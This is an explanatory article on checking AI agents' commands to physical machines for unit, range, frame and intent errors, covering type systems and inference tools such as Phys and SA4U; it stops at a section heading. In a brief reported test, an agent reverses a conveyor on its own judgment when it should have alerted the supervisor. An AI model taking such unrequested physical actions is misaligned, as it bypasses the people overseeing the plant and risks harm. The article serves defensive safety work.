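# Checking the physical plausibility of AI agents' commands to machines

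## What makes a command to a machine physically implausible?

In a cyber-physical system, software measures and changes a physical process through sensors and actuators. Examples include waterworks, robot arms, drones and automated laboratories. Some of these systems now take commands from AI agents, in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software or hardware. These commands are often just a function name and a few numbers without units. The number 15 might mean litres a minute, litres a second or degrees, and the machine acts on whichever meaning is built into its software. A command is physically implausible if, with that meaning, it mixes up quantities, exceeds what the equipment can do, or would push the process past a safe limit.

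### The control loop and the agent

The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, describes these systems by their flows. An information flow turns the physical state into digital measurements, an action flow changes that state, and a decision flow uses one or both of the others. When a system has both an information flow and an action flow, they usually form a loop. In NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop*, sensors take measurements, and a controller uses these and a set point to work out what signal to send. Actuators such as valves and motors turn that signal into a physical effect on the machine or process being controlled, which engineers call the plant. Disturbances then change the plant's state, the sensors measure the new state, and the loop repeats.

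From here on, the plant is a water tank that can hold 1,000 litres and now holds 800. A level sensor measures the contents, a pump adds water at up to 60 litres a minute, and nothing flows out. An agent can call one function, run_pump(flow, duration). The operator wants 950 litres in the tank, so the sound command is run_pump(15, 10), which adds 15 litres a minute for 10 minutes, or 150 litres in total.

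A conventional controller could do this job with fixed logic, but an agent is less predictable. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide for plant operators, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build randomness into large language models (LLMs), so the same input may not produce the same output. The guidance places LLMs mostly on business networks, well above the controllers, and advises that operators almost certainly should not let LLMs make safety decisions. It also suggests error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds.

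### Three routes to an actuator

How much information a check has depends on how the agent sends commands to the pump. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this in a survey of agents that write programs for physical equipment.

The tank example uses a tool call, a structured request from an agent to run a named function with given arguments. The agent fills in the arguments using a schema, a machine-readable description of which arguments the tool accepts and in what form. It sees the result of each call before choosing the next. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. The agent has 61 tools, 13 of them on a server for motor control. Before that server sends any motor command, its code checks position limits, limit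 switches, the size of the move, the velocity and the duration. The researchers tested the motor commands on a simulated controller.

An agent can also write a program, such as a loop that reads the tank's level, works out a flow and runs the pump until the level reaches 950 litres. The program specifies in advance when to branch and what to repeat, so a person or a checking tool can read it before it runs. A fixed plan can also be checked beforehand. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres and then 246 metres along AI-planned routes in December 2025. NASA JPL credits the AI with the waypoints, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* also credits the company's model with writing the commands. Before the drives, engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a simulation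 of that particular rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth could have stopped a bad command in time.

In the remaining route, a neural policy, which is a network trained to act, maps sensor readings directly to motor commands without a program or a named function. On the tank, it would take in the level and output a pump speed at every control step. Such policies are also used outside robotics. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) cites a learned controller that shaped the plasma in a fusion device through its magnets. The values inside such a network have no declared types. A check can still compare the final output with the pump's limits, but the network contains no named flow variable to inspect.

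Even when a check can read all of a command, correct syntax is weak evidence that the command can be carried out. Li and colleagues cite ViLaIn, a system that translates instructions into formal planning problems. At least 99% of its problems were syntactically correct, but in its hardest domain only 58% led to a plan that a validator accepted, and this validation took place before any robot moved.

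### What the number leaves out

The call run_pump(15, 10) doesn't specify the dimensions or units of its numbers. A dimension is the kind of quantity, written as powers of base quantities such as length, mass and time. Flow, for example, has the dimension of length cubed divided by time. A unit is an agreed amount of a quantity. Several units can share one dimension, such as litres per minute and gallons per minute.

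Positions, angles and velocities also need a frame of reference, meaning an origin and axes to measure them against. Suppose the tank is a metre tall with straight sides. Its water surface is then 0.8 metres above the floor and 0.2 metres below a sensor in the lid. Software that treats the sensor's reading of 0.2 as a height above the floor will calculate that the tank holds 200 litres. One way to prevent this error is to fix the frame in advance. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a robot interface, *Agent2Act*, in which every motion target uses a common robot frame.

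A wrong origin usually raises no error. There is a close parallel when agents edit code. Althoubi (2026) found in *Look Before You Leap* that edits that located their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after the lines had shifted by one.

A physical type is a label that a program can check, giving a value's dimension and, where needed, its unit and frame. Even with such labels, a command can be wrong in other ways, so it is useful to distinguish four properties. A command is consistent if its numbers have the dimension, unit and frame that the receiving software assumes. It is possible if the equipment can carry it out. It is safe if carrying it out keeps the plant within its operating limits, meaning the permitted ranges and rates of change. It is wanted if it serves what the person in charge asked for, which cannot be determined from physics.

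### Static and runtime checks

A static check examines code, or a command's description, before anything runs. A runtime check examines an actual command while the system operates, so it can use live readings from the plant. The two differ in the information they can use as well as in their timing. For example, a check that reads the water level and then blocks the pump from starting is a runtime check, even though no water has moved.

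Static checks take little compute and can catch many invalid software commands. Althoubi ran one on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the part that compared a command's options with the tool's help text, which was sometimes incomplete. That limitation matters for machines too, because a static check can't verify the unit in a pump command if the pump's documentation omits it.

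### Six faulty commands

Each of the following commands would reach the pump as a well-formed call with two numbers in it.

| Case | What the pump would be running | Contents the tank would need to hold | Missing property | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A pressure in the flow field | 3 L/min for 10 min | 830 L | Consistent | Static, on dimensions |
| 2. 15 read as litres a second | 900 L/min for 10 min | 9,800 L | Consistent, possible, safe | Static, on units; range check after conversion |
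| 3. 15 read as US gallons a minute | 56.8 L/min for 10 min | 1,368 L | Consistent, safe | Static, on units; runtime, on the predicted level |
| 4. Too much water | 30 L/min for 10 min | 1,100 L | Safe | Runtime, on the predicted level |
| 5. The same, with the sensor reading 600 L | 30 L/min for 10 min | 1,100 L | Safe | Runtime, with independent evidence of the level |
| 6. A sound command nobody wanted | 15 L/min for 10 min | 950 L | Wanted | Comparison with the request, or human approval |

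In case 1 the agent reads 3 bar from a pressure gauge and enters 3 in the flow field. The pump runs slowly and the tank ends up 120 litres short. A range check would not catch the error, because 3 litres a minute is an ordinary flow. A static check on dimensions would catch it, because pressure (mass divided by length and by time squared) has different dimensions from flow. This check needs no facts about the tank, but the value must still be labelled with its unit.

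A dimension check can't catch the error in case 2, where the agent means litres a minute and the pump's software assumes litres a second, because both are units of flow. If each side declares its unit, a static check finds the mismatch, and software can convert the value. A range check can also catch the error, but only if it converts the 15 litres a second that the software assumes to 900 litres a minute before comparing it with the pump's maximum of 60. If it compares the unconverted 15 with 60, the command passes.

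An impossible command can still cause harm. Some pump software would cap the request at the maximum of 60 litres a minute. The remaining 200 litres of space would then fill in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and by the end of the ten minutes 400 litres would be on the floor. It is better to reject the command and give a reason. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* gives an example: Agent2Act tests whether the robot can physically make each proposed motion, and if no candidate passes, it returns the reasons to the model for revision.

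Case 3 is harder to catch because the misread number falls just inside the pump's range. Fifteen US gallons are 56.8 litres, so the tank overflows after about three and a half minutes. A runtime check that predicts the final level would stop the command, but only because it predicts an overflow, not because it detects the misread unit. If the tank had held 300 litres at the start, the same misreading would have left it at 868 litres instead of 450, and the check would have allowed the command. Only a declared unit exposes the error regardless of the tank's level.

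With case 4 the units are right and the range is right. What fails is a sum:

present volume + flow × duration ≤ capacity

Here the command would bring the tank to 800 + 30 × 10 = 1,100 litres, which is 100 over capacity. The same command would be fine if the tank contained 600 litres. A static rule strict enough to prevent the overflow would also reject good commands when the tank is emptier (a false rejection), so the check needs the present level. A safety filter, which passes, changes or blocks a command according to the plant's present state, could block this one or cut the flow to 20 litres a minute, which would fill the tank exactly. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, lists filters that screen every command among its safeguards because an erroneous output can drive actuators past their constraints with irreversible results.

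In case 5, that filter fails even though its arithmetic is correct. The sensor wrongly reads 600 litres, so the filter computes 900 and lets the command through. The error is in the state estimate, the software's best guess at the plant's condition, which the filter relies on. The Shanghai team points out that a reading depends heavily on calibration, timing, coordinate frames and measurement uncertainty. A runtime check could detect some sensor failures. If the sensor is stuck at 600, the reading will not rise by 30 litres a minute as it should, and a check that compares the level with the inflow can stop the pump early. If the sensor always reads 200 litres low, the reading rises at the normal rate, so detecting the problem would require a second sensor or a float switch near the rim.

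Agents themselves can introduce false information about the world. In the simulated missions of *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a drone searches for a target and a rover drives to it. When a corrupted coordinate arrived, an LLM with no enforced check guessed an approximate position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. The corrupted value was easy to recognise as invalid, but the guess that replaced it has the form of a valid coordinate, so a later check of form or range may well pass it.

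Case 6 repeats the original sound command, run_pump(15, 10), but the operator had only asked how long it would take to reach 950 litres. The command correctly passes every physical check. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar case from an actual test of conveyor control. A conveyor had failed to move forward, and the agent should have alerted the supervisor. Instead, it ordered the conveyor into reverse, with only the number 2 as the other argument, and explained that this might clear a jam. Evaluators marked the command wrong but gave the explanation 3 out of 5 for plausibility.

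*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a plan that misreads or omits the user's intent and one that the plant's dynamics or safety constraints rule out. When the paper's system cannot turn a plan into feasible control, it can identify the violated constraint and send that information back for replanning. The tank's equation does not include the operator's request, so catching case 6 requires comparing the command with that request or having a person approve the command before the pump starts.

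## How does a type system reject inconsistent units?

Case 1 of the six faulty commands put a pressure of 3 bar in the pump's flow field. A type system can reject such a command before it runs. A type is a label on a value or expression that determines which operations may apply to it. Most languages use types to catch errors such as dividing a number by text. Physical types extend the check to errors such as adding a pressure to a volume. Much of the theory comes from the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy, who studied the subject for his doctorate in the 1990s. In Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, he describes how it became a feature of F#, a Microsoft programming language.

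### The algebra of dimensions

The International System of Units (SI) has seven base quantities, but the tank needs only length, mass and time, so each dimension is a list of three whole-number exponents. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Adding or comparing two quantities requires identical exponents.

| Quantity | Length | Mass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
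| Volume (contents or capacity) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Duration | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flow × duration | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Pressure × duration | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The tank's overflow check was volume + flow × duration ≤ capacity. Flow × duration has exponents (3, 0, −1) + (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 0), which is a volume. Adding it to the first volume gives another volume, which the program can compare with the capacity, so the whole line is consistent.

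With a pressure in place of the flow, the product has exponents (−1, 1, −2) + (0, 0, 1) = (−1, 1, −1). This is the dimension of viscosity, and adding a viscosity to a volume is an error. The check fails at the addition, not the multiplication, because any two quantities can be multiplied. A mistake can therefore go undetected until a later operation. In *Avoiding Silly Mistakes with F# Unit of Measure*, Heath multiplies a salary by an exchange rate when he should have divided. The program compiles, and the only sign of the mistake is the unit of the answer, dollars squared per pound per year. If he had declared the result in pounds per year, the compiler would have rejected the line.

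Dimensions alone do not help with case 2, because litres a minute and litres a second both have exponents (3, 0, −1). *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997) puts units into the types. The algebra stays the same, but the base symbols are now litre, minute and second, so L·min⁻¹ and L·s⁻¹ are different types. *Measuring with confidence* (McBride, Nakov and Nordvall Forsberg, 2023) keeps dimensions in the types and restricts how numbers are converted to quantities and back. A programmer creates a quantity by calling a function named after a unit, which records the value on a common scale, and gets a plain number back by dividing by a unit. If there is no other way to create a quantity, a flow of 15 litres a minute can't turn into 15 litres a second inside the program.

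### Inferring the units of a function

Labelling every variable by hand would be tedious, and a compiler can do most of it. Kennedy (1994), in *Dimension Types*, extends Hindley-Milner inference, the method by which compilers for the ML family of languages work out types that the programmer has left out. Suppose someone writes the tank's prediction as a function with no labels:

predict(v, q, t) = v + q × t

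The compiler infers its units in five steps:

1. It gives each input an unknown unit: a for v, b for q and c for t.
2. It gives the product q × t the unit b·c.
3. The addition requires both sides to have the same unit, so the compiler records the constraint a = b·c.
4. It solves the constraint by substituting b·c for a.
5. Nothing restricts b or c, so it leaves them open.

Under the resulting type, predict takes a number in b·c, a number in b and a number in c, and returns a number in b·c, for all units b and c. Such a function is unit-polymorphic, meaning that one definition works for many units. It can predict the tank's contents from litres, litres a minute and minutes, or a rover's position from metres, metres a second and seconds. Kennedy points out that without polymorphism, a programmer couldn't even write a general squaring function.

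In the call predict(800 L, 3 bar, 10 min), b is bar and c is minute, so the first input should be in bar-minutes. The compiler then has to solve L = bar·min. This equation has no unknowns that could make the two sides match, so the compiler reports an error.

Solving such equations is called unification. Ordinary unification compares symbols literally, and would treat metre × second and second × metre as different. Units can be multiplied in any order and grouping, the unit 1 changes nothing, and every unit has an inverse. Mathematicians call a system with these laws an abelian group, and Kennedy's algorithm solves equations under them by working on the exponents. Kennedy's slides *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#* (2008) work through an example with two unknown units, u and v:

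u³·v² = kg⁶

The algorithm repeatedly takes the unknown with the smallest exponent and substitutes for it to reduce the other exponents. Replacing v by v·u⁻¹·kg³ leaves u·v² = 1, and replacing u by u·v⁻² leaves u = 1. Undoing the substitutions gives the general solution in whole-number powers, u = w⁻² and v = w³·kg³, where w is any unit. For example, u is dimensionless and v is kg³ if w is 1, and u is kg² and v is dimensionless if w is kg⁻¹.

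A compiler that always finds the most general solution can give a function its principal type, from which every other valid type follows by substitution. The 1994 paper states that its algorithm finds a principal type for any program that has a valid type. The later slides report a complication at step 5, where the compiler decides which unknowns to leave open. The usual rule never accepts a bad program, but it rejects some good ones. In Kennedy's example, it rejects a function that takes a quantity x, defines a helper that divides x by its argument, and applies the helper to a mass and then to a time. Kennedy fixes this by rewriting the unknowns in a simpler form before the compiler decides which to leave open.

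These types also require all the numbers in a list to share a unit, but a controller might hold the tank's level, flow and temperature in one vector. Griffioen's *Type Inference for Linear Algebra with Units of Measurement* (2013) extends Kennedy's types to vectors and matrices with mixed units, and keeps principal types.

### What a correctly typed program guarantees

A program can add litres to seconds without failing, because the processor just adds two numbers. It is therefore not obvious what counts as a unit error. In *Formalizing an Extensional Semantics for Units-of-Measure* (2008), Kennedy considers a program correct in its units if its behaviour stays the same when the units of measurement change.

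Case 1 fails this test. With the pressure in bar, the overflow check computes 800 + 3 × 10 = 830 and passes the command. In kilopascals the same pressure is 300, so the check computes 800 + 300 × 10 = 3,800 and blocks the command, although nothing in the plant has changed. When the input is a real flow, the check computes 800 + 15 × 10 = 950 against a capacity of 1,000 litres. In cubic metres it computes 0.8 + 0.015 × 10 = 0.95 against a capacity of 1, so the command passes in either unit.

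Kennedy had proved in 1997 that every correctly typed program in a small language with ordinary arithmetic has this property. Suppose a function f accepts a number in any unit u and returns one in uⁿ. Then for every positive conversion factor k:

f(k·x) = kⁿ·f(x)

For example, converting the input of a squaring function from kilograms to pounds multiplies the input by about 2.2 and the output by about 2.2². The proof compares a program with a copy of itself running in rescaled units, and shows that each typing rule preserves the expected scaling between the two.

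The result makes it possible to deduce facts about a function from its type, without reading its code. Take a function that computes how long a tank takes to fill. For all units a and b, it accepts a volume in a and a flow in a/b, and returns a time in b. One can choose the unit of volume so that the volume is 1, and then the unit of time so that the flow is 1. Only the value f(1, 1) is left to determine. For positive inputs, the function must therefore be

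f(volume, flow) = constant × volume ÷ flow

The constant ought to be 1, but the type can't ensure that. A function that returned half the true filling time would have the same type.

This is a special case of a theorem in the 1997 paper that extends the Pi theorem, a classical result of dimensional analysis, to programs. Physicists use the Pi theorem to show, for example, that the period of a simple pendulum doesn't depend on its mass.

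Some functions can't be written with a fully general type. Kennedy proves that basic arithmetic can't produce a useful square root function that takes a number in u² and returns one in u, for any unit u. Finding a root numerically requires a first guess in u, but zero is the only number in u that the program can construct from its input. The programmer can pass in a guess as an extra input, or the language can provide a built-in square root.

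The proof covers only code that the type checker has examined. In his 2008 slides, Kennedy asks what would justify giving a unit type to a function that is machine code, an analogue computer or a person doing sums. His answer is the same scaling property, which doesn't depend on how the function works. If nobody can check a component's code, this property suggests rescaling the inputs to test whether the output changes by the right factor. Such tests can disprove the claimed type, but a finite number of them can't prove it.

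### Before the run, during it, or in a proof

F# checks units when it compiles a program. In Microsoft's F# documentation page *Units of Measure (F#)*, a general addition function accepts 3.1 m/s and 2.7 m/s, but the compiler reports an error if the second number is 1.2 m. F# treats a number without a unit as dimensionless. If run_pump were an F# function that took litres a minute and minutes, run_pump(15.0, 10.0) would therefore not compile, even though 15 and 10 are the right numbers. The caller would have to write `15.0<L/min>` and `10.0<min>`.

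The compiler then erases the units, so they add no overhead when the program runs, but the running program can't check or print them. A number that arrives from outside at run time, such as an argument from an agent, has no unit until the programmer's code attaches one, and the compiler can't verify that the sender meant the same unit. According to Kennedy's F# slides, early users at Microsoft asked for a way to assert the units of external code. Three of them, who worked on machine learning, games and physics simulation, also said that the feature caught unit errors, though the slides give no counts.

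Other systems keep the unit with the value and check it as each operation runs. McBride and colleagues mention the Python library Pint as an example. A run-time library can handle values that arrive while the program is running, but it finds an error only when the faulty line runs. For example, a mistake in code that handles a nearly full tank can go unnoticed until that code runs.

Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, offer a third approach. In *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL*, Foster and Wolff (2023) define the SI in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using about 2,500 lines of definitions and proofs. Their types record a dimension and a system of units, so comparing 20 metres with 30 pounds is a type error, and moving a length from the British imperial system to the SI requires an explicit conversion. Even units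 with the same name can need converting. Foster and Wolff give the international yard as 0.9144 metres and the imperial yard as 0.9143993 metres. The proof assistant can also prove that a conversion is right, for example that 25 metres a second equals 90 kilometres an hour. Engineers can use such definitions to reason about a model of a machine before they write its control software.

### Adding ranges to types

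None of these unit types would stop a command for 900 litres a minute. A refinement type can, because it adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. The pump's flow could have the type

{ q in L/min, where 0 ≤ q ≤ 60 }

A checker can accept a fixed value of 15 litres a minute and reject 900 before the program runs. If an agent supplies the value during operation, the checker can't check it in advance. The programmer then has to write a runtime test, such as "if q is between 0 and 60", and call the pump only if the value passes. The static check guarantees that no path through the program reaches the pump without this test.

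Conditions can also link several values, for instance by requiring that v + q × t is at most 1,000 litres, but they are harder to check than units. Unit inference always finishes with an answer. Languages with rich refinements, such as F\*, pass their conditions to an automatic solver, and no solver is guaranteed to decide every condition.

*Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (Haynes, 2026) combines units with ranges in a design for Clef, a programming language Haynes is developing. Its treatment of units follows Kennedy. For ranges, the compiler collects bounds from fixed numbers, tests in the code and declared limits, and uses them to choose how to store each number. If no available format covers the range, it reports an error. Haynes keeps units and ranges separate because a dimension does not determine a quantity's size. A length in metres could be the width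 of a molecule or the distance to a star.

He also observes that a literal (a number written directly in the code) "supplies no physical unit by itself". In run_pump(15, 10), for example, the 15 has no stated unit. The compiler can infer its unit from the surrounding code, but some declaration has to supply the first unit. The compiler would apply the same rules to a program from an AI agent as to one written by a person.

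Much of this is still a plan. Haynes cites specific compiler code for some details of inference, but describes all the components, including the inference engine, as under active development. He presents the choice of number formats as a design and the editor displays as future possibilities. He also leaves for future work a proof that the unit rules work correctly together with the rules for ranges and memory. He does not measure how many unit errors the system catches.

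A companion paper, Haynes's *Decidable By Construction* (2026), arranges the checks in four tiers:

- Tier 1 infers units and other structure.
- Tier 2 checks local arithmetic and number formats.
- Tier 3 applies general theorems from a library.
- Tier 4 compares whole executions or probability distributions, and is the only tier where Haynes expects programmers to add proof annotations.

Tier 1 has the most established theory of the tiers because its central proposition is Kennedy's result about principal types. In Haynes's example, the compiler accepts force minus mass times acceleration but rejects the same expression if velocity replaces acceleration. For the higher tiers, he proposes ways to connect existing proof methods to Clef programs.

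### What dimensions cannot distinguish

Torque and energy have the same exponents, because both are a force multiplied by a distance. If a program sends a motor an energy of 5 joules as its torque setting, a dimension check accepts it as 5 newton metres. McBride and colleagues suggest giving the two quantities separate base dimensions. The drawback is that multiplying a force by a distance could then give either quantity, so the programmer has to state which. They consider it more principled to record the kind of quantity alongside its unit, using an existing scheme called the M-layer, but they don't implement this.

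Angles have a similar problem. An angle in radians is the length of an arc divided by its radius, so all its exponents are zero and Kennedy treats it as a plain number. If an agent intends to turn a valve by 15 degrees but sends 15 to software that expects radians, the software would command more than two full turns, and a dimension check would not detect the error. F# lets programmers declare any name as a unit, so they can prevent this by declaring radians and degrees as separate units, though this requires some extra code wherever a function such as sine expects a plain number. McBride and colleagues hope to add a general way of tracking dimensionless ratios, which would also separate radians from steradians, the unit of solid angle.

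Temperatures cause trouble because zero on the Celsius scale is not absolute zero. A reading of 5 °C equals 41 °F, but a rise of 5 °C is a rise of 9 °F. The sample code in Microsoft's documentation uses one type for both, so its conversion function would turn a command to heat something by 5 °C into a command to heat it by 41 °F. Foster and Wolff's definition of Celsius adds 273.15 to get kelvins, which is also right for a reading and wrong for a rise. Kennedy's invariance theorem covers only conversions that multiply by a factor, so it doesn't apply to converting Celsius readings.

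The usual remedy is to give readings and differences separate types. Subtracting two readings gives a difference, and adding a difference to a reading gives a reading, but adding two readings is an error. Positions and displacements need the same treatment, because a position depends on the origin of its frame of reference.

Finally, a wrong number can have the right unit. For example, the introduction to Foster and Wolff's paper mistakenly converts 30 pounds to about 9.07 kilograms, when the correct figure is about 13.6. Both are masses, so a dimension check would accept either. Their proof assistant could catch such an error in a formal conversion, because the answer would contradict the definition of the pound, but it doesn't check the paper's prose. In F#, the programmer enters conversion factors by hand, and the compiler would accept 100 grams per kilogram even though the correct factor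 is 1,000.

Unit definitions can also be wrong. A sample in Microsoft's documentation defines the newton as kg·m/s instead of kg·m/s². With that definition, the compiler would wrongly accept mass times velocity as a force and reject mass times acceleration. Checking definitions against known equations, as Foster and Wolff do for the SI, can expose such mistakes.

A refinement type or an analysis like Haynes's can check a command's own numbers against a range. But a fixed range of 0 to 60 litres a minute would still allow cases 3 and 4, because the pump can deliver both flows.

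## Can units and frames be inferred in code that does not declare them?

A compiler that infers units still needs a few declarations to start from, such as the `<L/min>` after a number in F#. Most robot and drone code has none. It stores speeds, angles and water levels as plain numbers, with units given at most in comments or variable names. Researchers have built checkers that infer units and frames from the libraries a program uses, the names of its variables, the conventions of robotics, and the program's behaviour in a simulator.

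### Why programmers leave units out

Robot programmers rarely use the languages and libraries that let them declare units. In *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) examined 213 open-source robot systems. None used a language with built-in units, such as F#, and only three used Boost.Units, a C++ library that checks units during compilation. In *SA4U*, Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that popular open-source drone firmware doesn't use such libraries either, and they cite research suggesting that the work of annotating variables is a main reason.

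The particle-physics simulator in *CORSIKA 8* (2026) declares its units in full. Its code uses a separate C++ type for each physical quantity instead of plain numbers, and the compiler rejects any calculation with inconsistent dimensions. Particle physicists often set the speed of light to 1 so that they can write E² = p² + m², but types based on SI units reject that equation. So CORSIKA 8 keeps a separate system of units for such formulas and converts between the two systems in a few places.

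Inference can reduce the number of variables a programmer has to annotate. CamFort, the tool in *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024), first suggests a small set of variables whose units determine all the others. The programmer annotates those, and CamFort works out the rest and writes them into the code as comments. In the tank's prediction, v + q × t, if v is in litres and t is in minutes, q must be in litres a minute. But a programmer working on a large program written by other people may not know the units of even a few variables.

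### Units from shared libraries

Ore and his co-authors annotated the libraries that many programs share, so that individual programs needed no annotation. Their checker, Phriky-units, works on code for the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which software components exchange messages in standard formats. One such message has a field for a robot's forward velocity, which must be in metres a second because ROS uses SI units by default. The researchers, two of whom already knew ROS well, took three to four days to record the units of 246 fields and function results from seven libraries.

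Phriky-units looks up the units of any variable that comes from these libraries and carries them through the program's arithmetic. It reports an error when code adds or compares quantities with different units, or assigns values with different units to the same variable. The units of many variables and constants remain unknown. If the code multiplies a quantity with known units by one with unknown units, the checker treats the result's units as partly unknown. If the code adds the two, the checker assumes that their units match. It marks reports that depend on unknown units as low confidence.

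In the code for a robot called Romeo, a function that calculated the distance to a goal added metres to square metres. The C++ compiler accepted this because both values were ordinary numbers. The developers fixed the code as soon as the researchers asked about it.

Across the 213 systems, Ore and colleagues judged 40 of the 46 high-confidence reports to be real inconsistencies, but only 64 of the 171 low-confidence ones. Numbers written without units caused many of the false alarms. In one drone program, the checker could not infer the unit of the number 10,000, so it wrongly reported a mismatch.

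Code with a real unit inconsistency can still work as intended. In 33 of the 40 high-confidence cases, one variable had received more than one unit, which can happen when a programmer reuses it for a different quantity. The team showed eight examples to robotics researchers and received ten sets of answers from six laboratories. Across the 80 answers, respondents called the code problematic 45 times, said "maybe" 27 times and said "no" 8 times. One respondent warned that the checker would flag hacks that work.

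### Units from variable names

Most variables in a robot program don't come directly from a shared library, but many have informative names. *Phys* (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018) uses these names as evidence and attaches a probability to each, because names can mislead.

Take the variable `linearSpeedXMps_`. Phys has a table of 41 common terms, in which "speed" stands for metres a second. It divides the length of the match, five letters, by the length of the longest term in the table, twelve letters. It then converts the result into a probability:

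0.5 + 0.5 × 5/12 ≈ 0.71

A probability of 0.5 means the name provides no evidence either way. Phys also uses how the code handles a variable. For instance, the argument of a sine function is probably in radians, and two variables that are added together probably share a unit. Phys links all these clues in a graph and updates the probabilities until they stop changing. To limit false alarms, it reports an error only if the three most likely combinations of units are all inconsistent.

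This method exposed an error in the control code of a wheeled robot. The program subtracted a speed in metres per second from a wheel's rotation rate, whose unit is "per second". No library specified the speed's unit, but Phys combined several clues and assigned a probability of 0.81 to metres per second. The wheels would still turn in the right direction, but their speed would be wrong by a factor that depends on their radius. Kate and colleagues point out that an engineer might blame the motor controller and adjust its settings, which could make the robot unstable.

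In a test on 30 files, Phys inferred units for 783 variables that did not come from the shared libraries, compared with 302 for Phriky-units. More than 88% of the units Phys inferred were correct. The researchers limited this test to 30 files because they had to work out the correct units by hand. On 90 files, Phys reported about twice as many inconsistencies as Phriky-units, and 85.3% of those Phys reported were real.

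### Frames as types

Neither Phriky-units nor Phys would detect that the tank's level sensor measures down from the lid while the software expects a height above the floor, because both values are in metres. Robots have many more chances for such errors, because each camera, wheel and arm joint can have its own frame. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) mentions a simple commercial robot with as many as 81 frames.

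ROS arranges frames in a tree. The programmer defines each frame's position and orientation relative to its parent, and ROS combines these definitions to convert a position between any two frames. A robot with 13 frames needs only 12 definitions for all 156 conversions. But ROS doesn't check before a program runs whether the definitions make sense.

PhysFrame gives each frame a type that records the frame's name, its parent's name, the position of its origin and the directions of its axes. It also gives types to conversions between frames. It gets much of this information from ROS conventions. For example, the x axis should point forward, y left and z up in the frame of a robot's body, while x should point right, y down and z forward in the frame of a camera's image.

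One of the paper's examples comes from code that connects a mapping program to ROS. The mapping program uses the image convention, so the code has to rotate the axes, apply the mapping program's result and rotate the axes back. The programmer forgot the last step. PhysFrame combined the rotations in the code and found that the result had x pointing right, y down and z forward. ROS uses x forward, y left and z up, so PhysFrame reported a type error. According to the paper, a bug like this could be devastating if the robot relies mainly on its camera.

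Kate and colleagues ran PhysFrame on 180 ROS projects. They chose seven because their histories included a frame problem and picked the other 173 at random from two groups. The checker reported 190 inconsistencies, and the researchers judged 154 to be real. They classed 138 as technical debt, meaning flaws that make code harder to maintain or reuse, and the other 16 as correctness problems. Missing frame names accounted for 92. Reports of wrong conversions were less reliable, with 8 of 17 real.

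The researchers sent 52 reports to the developers of active projects and received 18 replies. In 15 cases the developers fixed or acknowledged the problem. In the other three they declined, because they didn't expect anyone to reuse the code or no longer maintained it.

PhysFrame can't always determine what a rotation is for. A quarter turn in the code may convert between two axis conventions, or it may describe a camera mounted sideways. PhysFrame treats it as a conversion, which is more common. Kate and colleagues expect that a complete and reliable check would be possible if programmers declared their frames.

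### Units from a simulated flight

SA4U, the checker by Taylor and colleagues, looks for errors in drone firmware. They cite a study in which unit errors made up more than 10% of the bugs in such firmware and more than 30% of those errors caused crashes. Drones and their ground stations often exchange messages in the MAVLink format, whose definition files state the units of thousands of message fields. More than 450 fields give distances in metres, but 35 use centimetres.

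In SA4U, a type is a pair (unit, frame). The unit consists of powers of the SI base units and a scale factor, which SA4U stores as a base-10 logarithm. A metre has scale 0, a centimetre −2 because it is 10⁻² metres, and a microsecond −6. Multiplying two quantities multiplies their scale factors and so adds the logarithms, which keeps the equations linear and therefore solvable. If SA4U stored the factors themselves, the equations would contain products of unknowns, and no general method can solve all such equations in whole numbers.

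The definition files cover only the messages, so SA4U finds the types of other variables by watching the firmware fly a simulated drone:

1. It adds code that records the values of the firmware's longer-lived variables, at most once a second.
2. The firmware flies the drone in a physics simulator. In the paper's tests, the drone took off, visited eight waypoints and landed.
3. SA4U also records the drone's true altitude, velocity and other physical quantities, whose units it knows.
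4. It compares the variables with these quantities and deduces types using three rules.
5. It reads the source code and turns each operation into a constraint on the types.
6. It passes the constraints to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If they can't, SA4U reports an error.

The three rules in step 4 are easy to apply to the water tank. Suppose a simulator knows that the tank holds 800 litres.

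- **Equal values:** if a variable always stays close to the true contents, it has the same type. A variable that reads 800 now and 815 a minute later is probably in litres.
- **Proportional values:** if a variable is always a fixed multiple of the true contents, its unit differs by that factor. A variable that reads 0.8 and then 0.815 is probably in cubic metres.
- **Predicted values:** if the true contents eventually reach a variable's value, the two share a type. A variable set to 950 before the tank fills to 950 litres is probably a target in litres.

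Such matches can be coincidences. SA4U ignores small constants and variables that the program writes only once, but in one case it could still assign centimetres to an emergency altitude that was in metres.

### Subtracting metres from centimetres

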